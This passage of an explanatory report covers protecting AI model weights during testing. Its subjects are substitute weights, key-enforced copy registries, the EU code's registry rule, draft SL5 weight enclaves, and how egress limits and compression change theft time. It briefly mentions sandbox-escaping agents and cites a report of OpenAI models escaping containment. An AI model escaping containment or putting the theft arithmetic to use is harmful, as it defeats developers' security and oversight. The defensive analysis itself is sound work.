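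| Interpretability and fine-tuning | None, but the work can take place in a weight enclave | Not applicable |

Suppose a new inference server runs out of memory after an hour. To find out why, an engineer needs weight tables with the right dimensions and number format, but not the trained values. vLLM, a widely used free program for running language models, has a "dummy" loading option that fills the tables with random values instead of reading a checkpoint. The resulting model takes up the full 2 TB but produces gibberish, and a thief who copied it would not get the trained weights.

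A model with random weights seldom ends its answers at a sensible point, so the engineer has to set their length herself. In a mixture-of-experts model, random weights also distribute work among the experts differently than real weights do. To correct this, the production server can count how often it uses each expert, and the test program can imitate those counts. Poolside's XS.2 has 256 experts in most of its 40 layers, so this takes at most 10,240 numbers, which are almost useless to a thief. The imitation isn't perfect, because the counts don't record which experts the model tends to use together.

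Some faults depend on the real values of the weights, such as a calculation whose result is too large for the number format. If the engineer can trace the fault to one layer, she can work with only that layer's weights and the input that triggered the fault. In a 2 TB model with 100 equal layers, one layer is 20 GB and can't be used by itself to answer questions. She still has to delete it afterwards, because faults in all 100 layers could otherwise leave the whole model in a debugging folder.

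Engineers can also keep weights out of many crash dumps. Linux lets a program exclude parts of its memory from a dump, so an inference program can exclude the areas that hold the weights. It also has to exclude any temporary copies it has made elsewhere in memory.

Many faults have nothing to do with the model. A scoring program that crashes on an answer containing a quotation mark will crash whichever model wrote the answer. Most of the common failures in the Shanghai records were script errors of this kind. An engineer can debug such errors with a published model of a billion parameters, which takes up 2 GB, fits on one accelerator and is already available to everyone. A model that small can't reproduce a fault in the way 16 accelerators exchange data, but full-size random weights often can. It may also be too weak to reach the faulty step of a long agent task, but the engineer can then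 play back answers that the real model gave earlier.

Benchmarks and most red-teaming need the real model, but they can share an inference server. Besides ordinary answers, an endpoint can provide the probability of each possible next token, or access to a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Red teams can also fine-tune the model through an endpoint. The red team sends its training examples, the developer's machines adjust the model, and the team gets an endpoint for the result. This creates a modified copy, but it stays on machines the developer already guards.

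Endpoints still leak some information. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research that recovered the exact final layer of a model through queries alone. Other researchers trained imitations on a model's answers, but these usually performed much worse than the original. Either loss is smaller than losing the full set of weights, and a developer can make both less likely by limiting queries and the detail in each answer.

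Suppose a developer has twelve setups that each hold a full set of weights: three for debugging speed, three for debugging test programs, four for benchmarks and prompts, and two for interpretability and fine-tuning. The six debugging setups can use substitutes for the real weights, and the four for benchmarks and prompts can share one server, which leaves three full sets. If each set has a 2% chance of theft in a year, as in the earlier examples, the chance that at least one is stolen falls from 21.5% to 5.9%. These figures leave out the checkpoint store and the production servers, whose risk stays the same.

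### Registry, expiry and rekeying

The developer needs a registry of the copies that have to exist. Each entry should give the checkpoint, the machine that holds it, its purpose, who approved it and when it expires. A registry alone depends on people remembering to fill it in and act on the expiry dates, and Digi's staff forgot about their test database.

Encryption can make the registry harder to ignore. Suppose the developer encrypts each copy with a different key, and a central service releases the key only to the machine listed in that copy's registry entry. An engineer can still move the encrypted file to another machine, but she can't load the model there until she registers the copy on that machine.

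The same service can enforce the expiry date by destroying the key. The encrypted file and any backups of it may remain in storage for years, but nobody can read them, so there is no need to find and delete each one.

A server that has already loaded the weights no longer needs the key, so it could keep answering requests after the expiry date. The developer can prevent this by making the server renew its permission with the key service, say once a day, and shut down if the service refuses. The low-traffic checkpoint that OpenAI found six days after its July 2026 lockdown would probably have stopped much sooner under this rule. However, a fault in the key service could stop every server that depends on it. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer signing keys after a manual replacement caused an outage, so a developer should automate renewals and practise recovering from a failure.

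Separate keys also limit the damage from a single theft. If 40 copies share one key, a thief who gets the key can read any of the 40 files he can reach. There is a cheaper arrangement that looks safer than it is. The developer encrypts the file once with a data key, and then encrypts only this short data key separately for each machine. That avoids processing 2 TB for every copy, but all the machines end up with the same data key in memory, and a thief who takes it from one of them can open the files on the rest. With truly separate keys, a program that encrypts 1 GB a second needs, for each copy,

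$$\frac{2{,}000\ \text{GB}}{1\ \text{GB per second}} = 2{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 33\ \text{minutes}$$

Half an hour is acceptable for a copy that will last a month but far too long for a ten-minute test, which is another reason to run short tests on a shared server.

After a suspected theft, rekeying requires the same work. Changing only the keys that protect the data key takes seconds, but doesn't help if the thief has the data key. The developer then has to encrypt the files again with a new data key. At 1 GB a second, the 120 TB of daily checkpoints from the earlier example would take about 33 hours, or almost ten days with the optimiser state included, although several machines can share the work. The developer also has to delete the old encrypted files and their backups, because the old keys can still decrypt them. Before starting, it has to remove the intruder's access. If he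 still controls a machine that is allowed to decrypt the weights, the key service will give that machine the new key too.

Rekeying doesn't protect unencrypted weights that have already leaked, because a thief doesn't need a key to read them. A developer may still be able to find out which copy leaked. Brown and colleagues tested forensic watermarks, which are identifying marks in the weights, and judged that they needed few resources and were reasonably robust. If each registered copy had its own mark, the developer could trace a stolen file that turned up online to one entry in the registry. The marks wouldn't help if the thief never shared the file.

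### RAND's advice and the European code

In 2024, RAND recommended centralising all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) addresses tracking the copies a developer already has. For unreleased weights, its security appendix calls for "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored".

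A developer with a hundred copies could therefore satisfy the registry provision by listing all hundred, but RAND would want it to have fewer. The two approaches work well together because a developer can't centralise copies it doesn't know about. The Code mentions RAND's report as relevant guidance.

The appendix also covers some of what testing leaves behind. It recommends that developers receive an alert when somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device. They should keep encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to protect them, and decrypt weights only for legitimate use and only into memory that doesn't persist, which would rule out a readable copy in a disk cache. They should also recheck at least every six months which people and programs may access the weights. But the appendix has no expiry dates for copies and no rule on rekeying, so a registered copy that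 nobody needs could stay on a disk indefinitely.

The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. A signatory can replace the registry with another measure if it explains how that measure provides the same accountability for every copy.

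The registry is internal, so a company that signs the Code doesn't have to send the registry to anyone. The company does have to describe its security measures to the Commission's AI Office in a report on each model, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. It might not write such a report for a research model that it never intends to sell.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. By 26 August it had sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information about safety, security and training, Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). It didn't name the companies at first, but in October the responsible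 commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

None of these reports mentions a registry of weights, but the Commission may have asked for one as part of a broader question about security. It may also have discussed registries privately with some developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left some developers out of the requests because it was already in close dialogue with them. So it is unknown whether any regulator has seen a complete list of a developer's copies of its weights.

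Developers have their own reason to keep the registry current. The Code requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI found the further checkpoint ten days after the alert that led it to its agents. A company that starts looking for copies only after a breach may have to file its first report before it has found them all.

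### Weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard

SL5 means Security Level 5, a term from RAND's 2024 report. Thiergart and colleagues wrote version 0.1 of the draft standard, from March 2026, to defend against an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft is a proposal, so it isn't evidence of how any developer works today.

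The whole SL5 network would have no connection to outside networks. Within it, the weight enclaves would be smaller networks with stricter rules:

| Inside a weight enclave | Elsewhere in the SL5 network |
|---|---|
| Training, inference and fine-tuning of the most sensitive models | Lower-risk models |
| Interpretability research that needs the weights | Work that reaches a sensitive model only through an interface |
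| Only code that has passed testing and carries a signature | Quick experiments with code that nobody has fully reviewed, in confined machines |

Under these rules, most evaluation could take place outside the enclave. The inference server would be inside, and the sandboxes and scoring programs outside could send it requests through a controlled interface. An agent that escaped its sandbox would still have to get through the enclave's boundary.

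Anyone who can run a program of her choice next to the weights can write one that copies them. The draft therefore bans interactive coding inside an enclave, so a researcher couldn't open a console there and try one command after another. She would write her program outside, have it tested, and send it in with a cryptographic signature. The accelerators would run only programs with a valid signature, and changing even one character of a program would invalidate its signature.

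A signature proves that somebody approved the program, but the approval can be mistaken. Operations that are harmless individually may also leak data when combined. The draft suggests either fixing the order in which approved operations can run or joining them into larger units that reviewers check as a whole. It leaves open whether this is feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability, which make up nearly all of an enclave's intended uses.

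Copying weights to a second enclave would take deliberate effort, because no network may connect two enclaves directly and somebody would have to carry the weights there. The draft also recommends requiring two people to approve operations on weights, including at least one from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Somebody would therefore know about each new location, but a team could still accumulate sixty checkpoints inside one enclave.

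The draft doesn't require rekeying or a registry of copies. Later versions may add both, because this first version covers only preparations that take years, such as buildings and chips.

### From 200 days to 25

The SL5 draft proposes enforcing an egress limit in hardware at the boundary of each enclave, so an intruder who controlled the software inside couldn't raise it. The draft doesn't specify a figure.

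Let $S$ be the size of the weights, $L$ the daily limit at each site, $c$ the factor by which a thief can compress the file, and $k$ the number of sites that hold the weights and have separate limits. If the thief takes an equal part from each site, the theft takes

$$T = \frac{S}{c \times k \times L}\ \text{days}$$

For 2 TB at 10 GB a day, this gives the 200 days of the earlier example, or 50 days if the file is compressed to a quarter of its size. If the thief takes half of the compressed file from each of two sites, the time falls to 25 days. The last column of the table assumes that the developer has a 1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, independently of the other days. The 1% is an invented figure.

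| Compression | Sites with separate limits | Days needed | Chance of noticing in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 200 | 86.6% |
| Factor of 4 | 1 | 50 | 39.5% |
| Factor of 4 | 2 | 25 | 22.2% |
| Factor of 16 | 1 | 12.5 | 11.8% |
| Factor of 16 | 2 | 6.25 | 6.1% |

The factor of 4 is realistic. It equals the reduction from two bytes per parameter to half a byte, which Brown and colleagues describe as achievable with high fidelity for ordinary use of a model.

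The factor of 16 is their own result, and the evidence for it is weaker. They tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard test when compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, a factor of about 14 from an original at 16 bits. A 7-billion-parameter version compressed to 1.52 bits answered 48.5% of the same test's questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing. They also suggest that a larger model might shrink by a factor of 160, but they measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. Nobody has published such a result for a frontier model. A cautious developer should still set its limit as if a factor of 16 were possible, because too loose a limit could let someone steal the model.

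With two sites, restoring the 200 days against 4-fold compression would require a limit of 1.25 GB a day at each site. Against 16-fold compression, the limit would be about 0.31 GB a day.

Evaluations can produce more output than this. At four bytes of text per token, a benchmark with 2,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each would produce 0.8 GB. That fits within the higher limit but would take more than two and a half days to send out under the lower one. The draft suggests reducing the output inside the enclave, such as by removing the model's intermediate reasoning or sending only combined results. The 2,000 scores alone take up a few kilobytes. An interpretability researcher would have to analyse her recordings inside the enclave, because at the earlier example's 2 MB per token, 1.25 GB would cover only 625 tokens.

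The formula also shows that keeping the same file at a second site gives it another route out. A developer can compensate by halving the limit at each site, but the calculation fails completely if there is a forgotten copy on a network with no limit. It also fails if someone carries out a drive, so the draft includes rules on vetting staff and controlling entry to buildings.

A limit mainly delays theft. If nobody is watching the network, the thief gets the model after 200 days instead of one day, though the developer may have a better model by then.

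### The cost to research

These measures slow research. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that some of the strict controls it was introducing on its testing infrastructure would slow its work, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). The article doesn't report by how much.

The ban on interactive coding could slow research more than any other rule, because research involves a lot of trial and error. Suppose a researcher needs 50 attempts to get an experiment right. If each takes five minutes at a console, she finishes in about four hours. If testing and signing take two hours per attempt, she needs 100 hours. She could instead make the first 45 attempts on a small published model outside the enclave and only the last five on the real one, which would take just under 14 hours. These figures are invented, but preparing outside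 the enclave clearly matters. This approach works less well when she is studying something that only the largest models do, since she can learn little from a small model about whether her experiment works.

The European code says developers should give evaluation teams, including qualified independent evaluators, whatever access their tests require. This may include a model's internal values and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code also says they should take the added security risk into account, and a developer could use that risk as an excuse to offer outside testers only an ordinary endpoint.

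Running the deeper tests on the developer's own machines would avoid a copy outside the company, but the developer could then see the questions and might train the next model on them. The European Commission's code forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission. The testers' programs would be harder to keep secret in an SL5 enclave, where somebody has to review all code before it runs. The developer could approve a general measuring program once and let testers supply their own questions as data. An unusual experiment would still need a new review, preferably by someone both sides trust.

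Testers using an endpoint also can't easily tell whether it runs the model the developer named. Anthropic's prototype for checking that answers come from a specific set of weights could help, if an outsider can verify the result.

Hardware protection isn't ready to replace these restrictions. Confidential computing uses special hardware to shield data while a program is processing it. *CloakLM* explains that, on current accelerators, confidential computing controls access to the memory holding the weights but doesn't encrypt that memory, so someone with physical access might still read it. Confidential computing also makes answers about 10–20% slower, and most inference runs without it. Thiergart and colleagues add that commercial products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks.

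Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what AI security needs most. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which is yet to be developed, came eighth. Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but the interests they disclose mostly concern auditing, red-teaming and monitoring agents.

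Slow hardware is less of a problem for evaluation than for a service that customers are using. If confidential computing makes a ten-hour benchmark take twelve hours, the results are still ready the next morning. Chips with better protection will take years, because manufacturers have to design it in from the start. The SL5 draft therefore urges developers to negotiate with manufacturers now. Meanwhile, developers can use random weights, shared servers and a registry on the machines they already have.
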